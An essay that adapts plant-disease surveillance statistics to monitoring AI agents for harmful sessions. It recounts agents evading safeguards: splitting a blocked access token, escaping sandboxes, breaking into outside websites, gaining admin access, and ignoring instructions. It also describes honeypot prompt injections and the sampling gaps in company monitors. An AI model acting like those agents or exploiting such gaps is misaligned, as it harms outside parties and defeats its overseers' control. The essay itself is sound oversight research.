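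Trees can also combine different kinds of surveillance. If two independent searches each give 78% confidence, the chance that both miss the problem is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%, so together they give about 95% confidence. Lázaro and colleagues warn that this works only if the design prevalence means the same thing in both searches. A plant survey and an insect-trap survey, for example, need a common unit such as the field. A company combining transcript review with alerts from its network logs would have to decide which alerts belong to which session. It would also have to check whether the two searches tend to miss the same sessions, because multiplying would then overstate the confidence.

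The method needs a yes-or-no result for every unit, which is hard to give when the harm depends on what an instruction allowed. Australia's polio surveillance has a similar difficulty. According to *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, an expert review can classify a case of paralysis as polio, as something else, or as "poliomyelitis compatible". To be cautious, a company claiming that a harm is absent could count as a case every transcript that its reviewers can't resolve.

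### Why the riskiest places can be the wrong places

In the examples so far, the best policy has been to put the whole sample in the riskiest group. In the first, checking one wide-permission session is worth checking 20 of the others. But Mastin, Gottwald and colleagues (2020), in *Optimising risk-based surveillance for early detection of invasive plant pathogens*, found that this can be a poor policy when neighbouring sites tend to be infected together.

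Mastin and colleagues studied citrus greening, a bacterial disease that an insect carries from tree to tree. Inspectors first found it in Florida in 2005, and it devastated the state's citrus industry in less than a decade. The researchers modelled Florida as it was before the disease arrived. They divided the state into one-kilometre squares and simulated 1,000 epidemics, in which the bacterium arrived with travellers from infected countries and spread from square to square. Each epidemic ran until 1% of the state's citrus was infected, which they chose to represent the point where the disease could no longer be controlled.

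In the main scenario, inspectors visit 20 squares a year and look at 50 trees in each, with a 50% chance of recognising a tree with a detectable infection. An optimisation algorithm searched for the arrangement of 20 squares most likely to find the disease before it reached the threshold. The best arrangement had eight clusters of sites and succeeded 97% of the time. Taking the 20 squares with the highest average infection produced only a few tight clusters and worked less well. Choosing squares at random, with odds proportional to their risk, spread the sites out and worked better than taking the highest-infection squares.

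Risk is still worth taking into account when choosing where to sample. For a 95% chance of early detection, purely random selection cost up to $88,689 a year, the best conventional risk-based method cost $19,282, and the optimised arrangement cost $8,859. Targeting by risk produced most of the saving, and spreading the targets cut the remaining cost by about half.

Mastin and colleagues explain the result with three patches of trees, of which inspectors can visit two. In two out of three equally likely outbreaks, the disease infects both upper patches. In the third, it infects only the lower one. The upper patches are each twice as risky as the lower one, so ranking by risk sends the inspectors to both. With a chance S of finding the disease in an infected patch, they succeed with probability

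(2/3) × [1 − (1 − S)²]

If they instead visit one upper patch and the lower patch, exactly one of the two is infected in every outbreak, so they succeed with probability S. The two strategies are equal at S = 0.5. At S = 0.7, spreading out succeeds 70% of the time and concentrating 61%. At S = 0.3, concentrating is slightly better, at 34% against 30%, because a second look at the likelier place helps more when a single inspection is likely to miss the infection.

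Test environments for agents could behave like the patches. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a fault in one of that partner's tests makes a fault in the others more likely. Once a company has read enough transcripts from one of these tests to have a good chance of noticing a fault, it may learn more from a different partner's tests than from another test by the same partner, even if the latter looks riskier.

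The optimised map has no counterpart for agents. It relied on a model of how the disease spreads, and the 97% is its success rate in further epidemics simulated with the same model. The result held up when Mastin and colleagues varied how often and where the disease entered the state. A company could use their simpler rule now, because choosing sites at random in proportion to risk needs only a rough risk score.

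### What could mark out a risky session

Blocked tasks are the risk factor with the best quantitative evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the security test behind the July break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved before the incident. During the incident, agents used an internal software service as an unauthorised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the rest (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

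Using 47 as a relative risk would be rash. It is based on tasks that agents discussed, not harmful sessions, and the agents were reading and copying one another, so their discussions are closer to one large event than to many independent ones. Even taken at face value, 47 would reduce the sample less than the invented relative risk of 20 did for wide permissions. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the total, so examining only those would shrink the sample by a factor of 93/22, or about four, to roughly 101,000 sessions.

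Other cases support the idea that risk is higher when a model meets an obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its access token, the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. Two of the four categories of unintended action that Anthropic reported in October also involve getting around a restriction or limit. A monitoring team could look for obstacles with little effort by counting refused requests and failed attempts in each transcript.

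Longer sessions should be riskier because they contain more actions. If every action carries the same small risk, a session with 1,000 actions is about ten times as risky as one with 100. Some evidence suggests that risk grows faster than session length. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It told one model to post its results only on Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI also attributes the July incident mainly to agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning effort. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic would have to compare them with harmless runs of the same tests to estimate a relative risk, and those may have been just as long. Long transcripts also take more effort to read, which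 reduces the saving.

An agent almost always needs internet access to break into someone else's website, so access is a useful risk factor, but a company may not know which sessions have it. OpenAI had not enabled internet access in many of its training environments, but on 26 May an agent got onto the internet anyway by making the internal software service send requests on its behalf. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Anthropic later found that its models had used various other sandbox misconfigurations, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. A company should therefore classify sessions by the connections that appear in the transcript or network log, since the settings may be wrong.

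The evidence on permissions is thinner and mostly concerns what an agent can damage. No published measurement supports a relative risk of 20 or any other number. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations with new safeguards, one agent connected without good reason to other machines running under its owner's name. It also tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. OpenAI rated this low severity, but wider permissions would have let the agent go further. As with internet access, the initial settings can be misleading. In June, agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator access to the internal software service, so a session that began with narrow permissions could end with very wide ones.

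Collections of incidents may suggest which risk factors to look for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Eighteen come from its own evaluations, where its staff picked the most interesting after a quick review, and most of the others come from companies' publications. Estimating a relative risk from such a list also requires knowing how common each factor is among ordinary sessions.

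A company can estimate the relative risk from its own sessions. Suppose it knows of 20 harmful sessions, ten of which had wide permissions, and a random check shows that 5% of all sessions have wide permissions. The relative risk is then (10/10) divided by (0.05/0.95), or 19. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 51. If the true relative risk were 7, the search of 41,700 sessions would give 79% confidence instead of 95%.

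### Keeping part of the sample random

That estimate is unreliable if the company found its 20 cases by searching mainly where permissions were wide. Wide permissions would then appear to carry a high relative risk whether or not they did, and the company would have a reason to search there even more. Random sampling avoids this feedback loop because it gives every session the same chance of being examined.

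Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests shows how a targeted search can go wrong. The company selected the transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but the AI agent it relied on to find them missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, and found its fourth incident among them.

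A modest random sample would almost certainly have missed that incident, which was a single run, but it might have caught the sorting error. If one in 1,000 transcripts outside the selected group had internet access, then by the rule of three, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts from outside the group would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one with access. Checking a transcript for an outside connection is also much easier than judging whether the agent did harm.

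Anthropic's wider search still relied on signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, as a risk factor. A first stage looked for these signs and passed about 2% of the transcripts, or 9.2 million, to Claude for review. This is a sensible way to look for attacks on outside systems, but an agent that deleted files on the company's own network might have left none of those signs. To have a chance of finding such a case, the company would also need to sample the other 98%.

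Swiss vets have combined the two approaches. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* (2011) describes annual surveys for two viral diseases of cattle, with a design prevalence of 0.2% of herds. The vets used a scenario tree to find the combinations of risk factors that made a farm most informative, such as imported cattle or a location near the border, and added the targeted farms to a baseline random sample. If the random part gives confidence C_R, the targeted part needs a confidence C_T such that

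(1 − C_R) × (1 − C_T) = 0.05

A company could first decide how much confidence it wants to keep if its assumptions about risk are wrong. If it chooses 50%, it needs about 99,000 random sessions in the base example. Targeted sampling must then provide 90% confidence, which takes about 32,100 wide-permission sessions if the relative risk is 20. The total of about 131,000 sessions is about three times what a purely targeted search needs, but less than a third of what a purely random search needs. If wide permissions turn out to make no difference, the company still has 60% confidence, compared with 25% from targeting alone.

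A smaller random share offers much less protection. If the company examined 40,000 wide-permission sessions and only 10,000 random ones, it would have about 95% confidence if the relative risk were 20, but only 30% if it were 1. At the design prevalence, the 10,000 random sessions would have only about a one in ten chance of including a harmful one. The company could still use them to estimate how common wide permissions, long runs and blocked actions are, and to check whether it has labelled its sessions correctly.

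## Sentinel sites and outside reports: detecting a problem early

Random and risk-based samples can support a claim that harmful sessions are rarer than some threshold. But a search that needs three months to reach 95% confidence may not find a growing problem until it has spread for three months. When the aim is early detection, success depends on how little the problem has spread when someone first finds it, so a site where problems appear early can be more useful than a representative one.

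### Predicting the prevalence at first discovery

Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, tested a rule of thumb for regular inspections. If an epidemic grows at a rate r per day, and inspectors examine N plants every Δ days, the average prevalence at first discovery is the growth rate divided by the sampling rate:

average q* = r / (N/Δ) = rΔ/N

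To see why, count the finds the inspectors should expect. They examine N/Δ plants a day, so at prevalence q they expect q × N/Δ finds a day. The prevalence meanwhile rises by r × q a day. Both quantities are proportional to q, so each further rise of a given size brings the same expected number of finds, however far the epidemic has got. By the time the prevalence reaches q, the inspectors should have made qN/(rΔ) finds, and the chance that they have made none is

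e^(−qN/(rΔ))

The prevalence at discovery follows an exponential distribution with mean rΔ/N, so in one outbreak out of 20 it will be at least three times the mean.

The derivation assumes that the inspectors were already at work when the pest arrived, that they choose plants at random, that the epidemic is still growing exponentially, and that the rounds are close enough together to count as continuous. It also assumes that they recognise every infected plant. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, relaxed the last assumption. With a detection probability S, and a delay of L days before an infection becomes detectable, the average becomes

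average q* = r × e^(rL) / (S × N/Δ)

Parnell and colleagues found that the original rule performed well against spatial models and data from real epidemics. In a doctoral thesis, *Simple models for complicated epidemics*, Taylor later simulated outbreaks among 1,000 plants in a square kilometre and found the rule less accurate for fast-growing pests that spread over short distances, especially when inspections were far apart. In *The value of volunteer surveillance for the early detection of biological invaders*, van den Bosch, McRoberts and colleagues (2023) found that, for growth rates between 0.2% and 2% a day, the approximations differ from the full model by less than 5% when inspectors examine more than 50 plants.

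Suppose that a harmful behaviour in AI agents doubles every week, a growth rate of ln 2 / 7, or about 0.099 a day. The company examines 10,000 randomly chosen sessions a day with a detection probability of 70%. On average, the prevalence at first discovery is 0.099 / (0.7 × 10,000), or one in 70,700. This growth is about five times as fast as the fastest in van den Bosch and colleagues' range, but the prevalence changes little between rounds because the company samples daily. The table varies one input at a time.

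| Monitoring programme | Average prevalence at first discovery | Exceeded in one outbreak out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sessions a day, 70% detection, no delay | 1 in 70,700 | 1 in 23,600 |
| 20,000 sessions a day | 1 in 141,400 | 1 in 47,200 |
| 35% detection | 1 in 35,300 | 1 in 11,800 |
| Two-week delay before review | 1 in 17,700 | 1 in 5,900 |

The delay harms early detection the most. The problem doubles twice in two weeks, so reviewing transcripts two weeks late is as bad as reviewing a quarter as many on time.

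By the same formula, the company must examine about 42,400 sessions a day to have a 95% chance of finding this growing problem before its prevalence passes one in 100,000. In the base example, a one-off sample of about 428,000 sessions gave 95% confidence at that design prevalence. The company therefore has to repeat that sample roughly every ten days for as long as it wants the protection.

The faster a problem grows, the more it is worth paying to detect it early. Mastin and colleagues compared two ways of finding *Phytophthora ramorum*, a disease of rhododendrons and larches, in the UK. Trained inspectors identified 65% of infected samples by eye, but symptoms could take 14 days to appear. A portable test identified only 53% but could detect infection after about three days, and it raised the cost per shrub from £10 to £16. The disease grows by only about 0.33% a day, so the 11 days saved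 hardly matter, and detecting it at a given prevalence would have cost 1.9 times as much with the test. The test would become the cheaper option at a growth rate of about 6% a day. If the disease doubled every week, the test would be about a third cheaper than inspection by eye. By the same reasoning, a company that expects dangerous behaviour to spread quickly should accept a somewhat less accurate monitor if it checks transcripts within hours.

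Finding the first case is also a reason to raise the estimate of prevalence. Van den Bosch and colleagues calculated the highest plausible prevalence after each round of inspections. For slow-growing ash dieback, this upper limit is 1.5 times as high when a round finds the first case as when it finds nothing. For fast-growing citrus canker, it is 2.5 times as high.

### What grows when the units are sessions

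A harmful session seldom causes another one, so growth in harmful sessions has to come from something that many sessions share. Copied instructions are the closest parallel to infection. Users pass prompts and configuration files to one another, and agents in some of the 2026 incidents left notes that other agents used. If a harmful instruction spreads this way, its growth may be roughly exponential at first. The company can easily measure this growth by searching all its transcripts for the copied text.

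If a faulty update to a shared tool reaches every agent overnight, the prevalence jumps to a new level and stays there, so the rule of thumb does not apply. The company can instead calculate the average wait for its first confirmed case. If it examines 10,000 sessions a day and detects 70% of the harmed sessions, the wait would be about a day and a half for a fault that harms one session in 10,000, and about two weeks for one that harms one in 100,000.

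In a staged rollout, the company decides how fast the new model spreads, which a plant-health service cannot do with a beetle. Suppose the company gives the model 1% of all sessions in the first week and doubles the share weekly, so that it handles all sessions after about seven weeks. If the model causes harm in one of every 1,000 of its own sessions, the prevalence across all sessions in the first week is one in 100,000. A random sample of all sessions would then need about 428,000 sessions for 95% confidence of detecting the harm, while a sample drawn only from the new model's sessions would need about 4,280. The company can refuse to enlarge the rollout until reviewers have resolved every flag in a sample of that smaller size.

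When the units are sessions, prevalence at first discovery also leaves out the harmful sessions that have already ended. An infected tree stays infected, so prevalence on the day of discovery reflects most of the damage so far, but a harmful session counts only on the day it happens. The average number of harmful sessions up to and including the first one found depends only on the share of sessions examined and the detection probability. If the company examines 1% of sessions with a 70% detection probability, each harmful session has a 0.7% chance of discovery, and the average is about 143, whether or not the problem is growing. Growth makes the 143 arrive sooner and makes any delay in review much worse. If the problem doubles weekly, a two-week delay raises the total to about 570.

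### Sentinel plants in an olive grove

When a disease stays hidden for a long time, more inspections may not help much. *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills olive trees, takes about 15 months to produce visible symptoms in an olive, and the tree can pass on the infection before then. In the Madagascan periwinkle, a small flowering plant, symptoms appear after about seven weeks. *Using 'sentinel' plants to improve early detection of invasive plant pathogens* (Lovell-Read, Parnell and colleagues, 2023) examines whether growers could plant periwinkles among their olives as an early warning.

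The researchers modelled a grove of 1,000 olive trees with a varying number of periwinkles. Each plant is healthy, infected without symptoms, or infected with symptoms. Every Δ days, inspectors examine a random sample of N plants, split in a chosen proportion between olives and periwinkles. They discover the outbreak when the sample contains a plant with symptoms. The researchers ran each strategy on 25,000 simulated epidemics and recorded the average share of olives infected at discovery. The baseline had the same number of inspections at the same intervals but no periwinkles. In the baseline, larger and more frequent samples found the disease earlier, consistent with the rule of thumb.

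Periwinkles helped most where inspection was sparse. Adding 50 periwinkles cut the infection at discovery by 54% when inspectors checked 25 plants every 150 days, but by only 16% when they checked 50 plants every 30 days. When they checked 100 plants every 30 days, the best of the three numbers of periwinkles tried was 200, which cut it by 11%. Frequent inspection of a large sample already finds the disease early, so sentinels add little.

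Adding sentinels sometimes reduced the benefit, because periwinkles also spread the disease. They reach the highly infectious stage sooner than olives and, under the model's assumptions, are more infectious even before symptoms show. With the sparsest inspections, raising the number of periwinkles from 50 to 200 reduced the benefit from 54% to 39%, because inspectors looking at only 25 plants could not make use of 200 sentinels.

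Inspecting only the sentinels could also be a mistake. With 50 periwinkles and a monthly sample of 50 plants, the best mix was 17 periwinkles and 33 olives, because inspectors who examined all 50 periwinkles every month would keep returning to plants they had recently found healthy. When inspections were 90 days or more apart, the best policy was to examine as many periwinkles as possible, because an old clean result is weak evidence of a plant's present state. Some combinations did worse than using no sentinels.

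These results come from a model that leaves out the layout of the grove and any costs, and assumes that inspectors never miss a symptom. Lovell-Read and colleagues varied the uncertain inputs and found that sentinels could still help in every case. But they assumed that the insects carrying the bacterium like olives and periwinkles equally. If the insects strongly prefer olives, too few periwinkles may become infected to provide a useful warning.

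### Closely recorded deployments

A sentinel site for agents could be a deployment that the company records in more detail than usual. Besides the transcript, the company might keep all network traffic and a copy of every file and permission before and after each session. Its own staff are the obvious people to start with, since recording customers this closely would raise privacy objections.

The value of the extra detail depends on how much is missing from ordinary transcripts. If deep recording raises the detection probability from 70% to 90%, each closely recorded session is worth about 1.3 ordinary ones, which may not justify the extra recording. But some harms might leave little trace in a transcript, such as when an agent starts a script that deletes data days later. If ordinary review detects 10% of these harms and deep recording detects 90%, one closely recorded session is worth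 nine ordinary ones. Like the periwinkle, deep recording may also reveal the harm sooner.

The olive grove example suggests two cautions. First, a sentinel deployment has to be exposed to the problem, so its agents need the same permissions, tools and kinds of task as agents elsewhere. A carefully run internal project with little internet access would detect little, like a periwinkle that no insect visits. Second, if the same 20 employees give their agents the same few jobs every week, reviewers will soon learn less from an extra session of theirs than from an ordinary customer's session.

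### Decoys for misbehaving agents

A decoy is a sentinel that no honest user has a reason to touch. Security teams have long set up honeypots, fake or deliberately vulnerable computers that record whoever attacks them. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted the idea to catch AI hacking agents. They put vulnerable servers on the public internet and hid prompt injections in them, which are text meant to instruct any language model that reads it. A model may obey this text, but a conventional attack script will ignore it. They also used response times to distinguish agents from other attackers. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or about one agent per million attempts. They could have missed an agent that ignored the hidden text.

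Later decoys count attacks and also try to disrupt them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind such attacks, describes two that try to keep the attacking agent occupied and away from the real target. AgentSnare adds fake files and services suited to what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap gives it a series of fake responses that build on one another. Another system, Mantis, can lead the agent to compromise its own operator's machine.

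Attackers have adapted too. *Say Shibboleth* reports that one hacking agent, Rouxii, identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues to look for, compared with 19% without them. *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing honeypots that use a language model to write the server's replies, allows for this by letting the hacking agents report a suspected honeypot and leave.

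All these systems target other people's agents. A company watching its own agents has an easier task in one respect, because it can place decoys where only those agents will find them and so avoid the millions of irrelevant attacks. It could put a fake password in each agent's working environment and raise an alarm if anyone tries to log in with it. Reading the password should not raise the alarm, because an agent tidying a folder may innocently read every file in it.

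Such a decoy could be useful even if most harmful sessions don't trigger it. Suppose a harmful session has only a 10% chance of triggering it, but the company places one in each of its million daily sessions. The rule of thumb uses the number of sessions covered multiplied by the detection probability, which is 100,000 a day for the decoys and 7,000 for reading 10,000 transcripts at 70% detection. If the prevalence of harmful sessions doubled every week, the decoys would on average reveal the problem when it reached about one in a million sessions, compared with one in 70,700 for reading transcripts. The decoys would also give reviewers very few false alarms to resolve.

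However, the 10% averages over very different kinds of harm. Fake passwords might catch half of the agents that steal credentials, but would catch none that submit false information through a public form, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did to the Philadelphia police. A tempting decoy might also provoke misbehaviour that would not otherwise have happened, and the number of alarms would then overstate the prevalence.

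### Reports from people who were not searching

Many pests are found because somebody notices something odd and tells the authorities. This is called passive surveillance, although the people reporting may be very active, like birdwatchers who record every species they see. Brown, Pérez-Sierra and colleagues (2020), in *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health*, argue that such reports are especially good at revealing threats that nobody had thought to look for. For example, an amateur plant gall enthusiast was the first to find the oriental chestnut gall wasp in England. In New Zealand, members of the public detected nearly half of all new exotic species found over three years.

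It is harder to say what it means when no reports arrive. Inspectors record the trees they found healthy, but the public does not send in notes about pests it failed to see. Caley and Barry (2022), in *The effectiveness of citizen surveillance for detecting exotic vertebrates*, point out that Australians will never record "No elephants, meerkats, or macaws were sighted". They argue that analysts can still calculate the strength of this kind of surveillance if they can estimate two things: the chance that somebody sees the animal if it is present, and the chance that a person who sees it reports it. If there are s sightings, and each has a probability ρ of leading to a report, then

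chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − ρ)^s

The number of sightings is uncertain, so Caley and Barry average this expression over the possible numbers of sightings. Sharing a photograph online adds to s, because anyone who sees the picture may recognise the animal and report it.

The reporting probability is hard to measure for a pest that has not arrived, so Caley, Welvaert and Barry (2019), in *Crowd surveillance*, estimated it from insects already in Australia. They compared 278 species of beetles and bugs that the public had reported to a national database in the two years to June 2016 with 196 species in the database that the public had not reported in that time. They scored each insect's size, colour, pattern and shape, noted whether it was a pest, and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of a report. They then corrected for deliberately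 oversampling reported species, for how widespread each species was, and for how many observers were active in its range.

Each extra point on a five-level scale of pattern multiplied the odds of a report by 3.3, and each point of colour doubled them. Being a pest multiplied them by 15.4 (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 36.9), which would raise a 5% chance of a report to about 45%. When Caley and colleagues tested the model on species held back from the fitting, it correctly classified 89% of the reported ones and 83% of the unreported ones. They concluded that the forestry industry might rely on the public to notice large, colourful pine sawyer beetles, but that citrus growers probably could not do so for the tiny insect that carries citrus greening. Nobody had uploaded a sighting of the green peach aphid, although it was spreading a damaging crop virus during the study.

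A simpler method breaks the chain into steps. *Eradication of Yellow Crazy Ants, Anoplolepis gracileps Smith, from Lismore* describes an Australian programme that estimated the chances that a property owner would notice a nest, that the owner would report it, and that someone would follow up the report. The programme entered each chance as a range in a scenario tree. It also searched 600 randomly chosen properties with the help of a trained dog.

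The same steps apply to agents. As an invented example, suppose that someone outside the company notices 20% of harmful sessions, 30% of those people report the problem to the right company, and the company properly investigates half of the reports. The probability of detecting a given harmful session is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%. The chance of at least one successful report would be 26% after ten harmful sessions and 95% after 100. The last step would often be the easiest to improve, because the company controls it.

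### Users, affected outsiders and incident databases

An agent's user is well placed to notice some harms, such as deleted files or an unexpected purchase, but has little reason to report the agent for breaking rules on their behalf. In the gym-booking case, the person with a reason to complain was the customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

That customer is an affected third party. Third parties see the harm but usually not its cause. They may mistake an agent for an ordinary bot or a human intruder, and even if they suspect an agent, they may not know which company runs it. The Philadelphia police had good reason to treat a single odd message as spam, but as a result Anthropic got no warning. Companies could make outside reports more likely by having agents identify themselves to the websites they visit and give an address for complaints, although an agent that is evading restrictions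 might not do so.

Reports from either group will include many mistakes, so the company has to decide whether checking them is a good use of reviewers' time. Van den Bosch and colleagues derived a test for the equivalent choice in plant health, where an expert can either verify volunteers' reports or inspect plants directly. Verifying reports is the better use of time if

time to inspect one plant / time to verify one report > false-positive rate / (1 − false-negative rate)

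The false-negative rate is the share of infected plants that volunteers miss. Suppose users report 3% of harmful sessions and one in 10,000 harmless ones. The right-hand side of the formula is then 0.0001/0.03, or one in 300. A reported session is therefore about 300 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, so it is worth checking even if the review takes 100 times as long. With a million sessions a day, reviewers would have only about 100 such reports to check. The formula assumes that the expert never makes a mistake, which is a safer assumption for a laboratory test on a leaf than for a review of a transcript.

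Incident databases, such as METR's list of 44 cases, mostly collect what companies, researchers or journalists have already found, so they are a poor source of first discoveries. If users and outsiders have reported no problem, a company should not count the lack of a database entry as further independent evidence that there is none. Caley and Cassey (2023) make a similar point in *Do we need to mine social media data* about software that would search social media for exotic animals. When people don't see the animals, as with most fish, there are no posts for the software to find. When people do see the animals, they usually report them anyway. The software would also add false alarms. When researchers searched Twitter for sightings of the koel, a migratory bird, their results included posts containing a Dutch word for "cool" and the name of a Bollywood actress.

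A database can still help people recognise the next case. Brown and colleagues note that publicity about current outbreaks and likely arrivals improves reporting. Similarly, a website owner who has read about agents submitting false forms may look more carefully at a strange submission. Publicity also makes trends hard to interpret, because reports may rise with attention even if the number of harmful sessions does not.

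### When silence is evidence of absence

A lack of reports can be strong evidence that something is absent. Caley and Barry give the example of wild skunks in Australia. Almost everyone accepts that there are none, although nobody surveys for them. A population of skunks would be hard to overlook, and many people would recognise one and mention it. The argument would fail for a small brown insect, because people could easily overlook it or fail to recognise it, however many lived nearby.

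Few harmful actions by agents are as easy to notice as a skunk, and nobody has measured how often outsiders report them. In the invented example above, the absence of reports gave 95% confidence that there had been fewer than 100 harmful sessions. If each of the three guesses behind that figure was double the true value, the chance of detecting each session is about 0.4% instead of 3%, and the confidence falls to 31%. It could be lower still if all 100 sessions affected the same website, because one inattentive owner could miss them all.

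Sentinels have a similar weakness, because they can miss faults that occur elsewhere. Suppose a company closely records one of its ten test environments and catches every fault there. If a fault affects only one environment, and is equally likely to affect any of the ten, the company has only a 10% chance of finding it. Sentinels still work as an early warning because a fault is useful to find wherever it occurs. But when the company finds no faults in the recorded environment, it has learned very little about the other nine. It could conclude more only if it had reason to think that faults nearly always reach the recorded environment, as they would if every new tool went there first.

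A company could use cases it already has to make a first estimate of the share of harmful sessions that outsiders report. It would count how many of the harmful sessions its own reviewers found in a random sample had also been reported independently by an outsider. If none of 20 had been, the company could say with 95% confidence that outsiders report fewer than about 14% of such sessions. That estimate would be too imprecise to support a claim that the behaviour is absent, but it would give the company a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as equivalent to a survey that found no harm.

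## The case for having automated monitors read every session

Plant-health services check only a sample of trees because they cannot send an inspector to every one. A company that runs AI agents already has most of the transcripts, and software can read all of those.

Suppose a company runs ten million sessions in a month, 100 of them harmful, and has a 70% chance of detecting each harmful session it reads. It will confirm about three of the 100 if it reads a random 428,000 sessions, as in the base example, and about 70 if it reads them all. The sample is enough to reveal a problem, but the company can't repair damage or warn website owners about harmful sessions it never read. If only one session is harmful, the company has a 3% chance of finding it in the sample and a 70% chance if it reads every session.

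Reading everything also lets a company connect sessions that look harmless on their own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on Anthropic's report of the same name, describes attacks in which someone used a stolen account or access key against the customer who owned it. Anthropic caught several of these only by looking across many requests. A company that reads a random 5% of sessions has a one in 400 chance of reading both parts of an attack split between two sessions.

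The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for reading every session. Anthropic argued in its August report that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misaligned model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), replied that the company did not notice the intrusions in its own cybersecurity tests until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. That review used transcripts Anthropic already had, so reading them earlier might have revealed the intrusions sooner.

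### How OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents

Both companies have moved towards full coverage, OpenAI further than Anthropic. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, and left out some other runs that used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the monitoring system that replaced this approach. Activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity, run on every piece of text the model generates. They pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

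OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. In August it extended the requirement to all other tool use by its Astra model. It estimates that the monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. By October the system had four automated layers before any human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

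The best outside estimates of OpenAI's coverage describe the system in July, before this expansion. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of traffic from its internal Codex coding agents.

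Anthropic reads some kinds of internal traffic in full and samples the rest. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, it described two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which normally contains the session up to that point. By August the second monitor ran on Opus 4.8. The table gives the shares of traffic read, as listed in the *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* commentary.

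| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

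These are shares of single exchanges, and the share of sessions in which at least one exchange is read can be much higher. If an agent does something harmful and then takes nine more actions, a monitor that reads prompts can see the harm in any of the ten exchanges. Sampling each exchange independently at 25% gives a 94% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.75^10). At 0.2%, the chance is 2%. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

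People read very little of this traffic. In April the two monitors flagged 1.2% and 1% of the internal traffic they read. A later stage discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags as likely false alarms and summarised the most worrying of the rest. Researchers then read about 50 agent runs a week from both monitors combined.

The April system did not cover reinforcement learning, which had separate monitoring, or most evaluations. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents.

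### Why detection probabilities multiply in a staged system

Running the best available monitor on every session would be expensive. Staged monitoring reduces the cost by having a cheap monitor read every session and pass a small share to a more expensive one. If the expensive monitor costs 20 times as much per session, running it on ten million sessions costs as much as running the cheap one on 200 million. If the cheap monitor reads all ten million and passes on a tenth, the total cost falls to that of running the cheap monitor on 30 million sessions.

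The saving comes at the expense of detection, because each stage loses some harmful sessions and the rates multiply, as they do for field inspection and laboratory testing. Suppose the cheap monitor passes on 80% of harmful sessions, the careful monitor flags 92% of those it receives, and reviewers confirm 95% of those. Out of 100 harmful sessions, 80 reach the careful monitor, about 74 reach a reviewer and about 70 end up confirmed:

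0.8 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.7

This is one way to arrive at the 70% in the base example. The later stages can't recover the 20 harmful sessions that the first monitor missed, so even a perfect careful monitor would raise the total only to 76%. Making the first monitor less selective may help more. If it sent three times as many sessions to the careful monitor and so caught 95% of the harmful ones, the total would rise to 83%, provided the later rates stayed the same. The computation required would rise from the equivalent of 30 million readings by the first monitor to 70 million.

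A company needs to test the whole chain, because each stage's rate has to describe the sessions that reach that stage. If two monitors each catch 80% of harmful sessions when tested separately, both will flag 64% of them if their misses are unrelated, 80% if they miss the same sessions, and only 60% if they miss entirely different ones.

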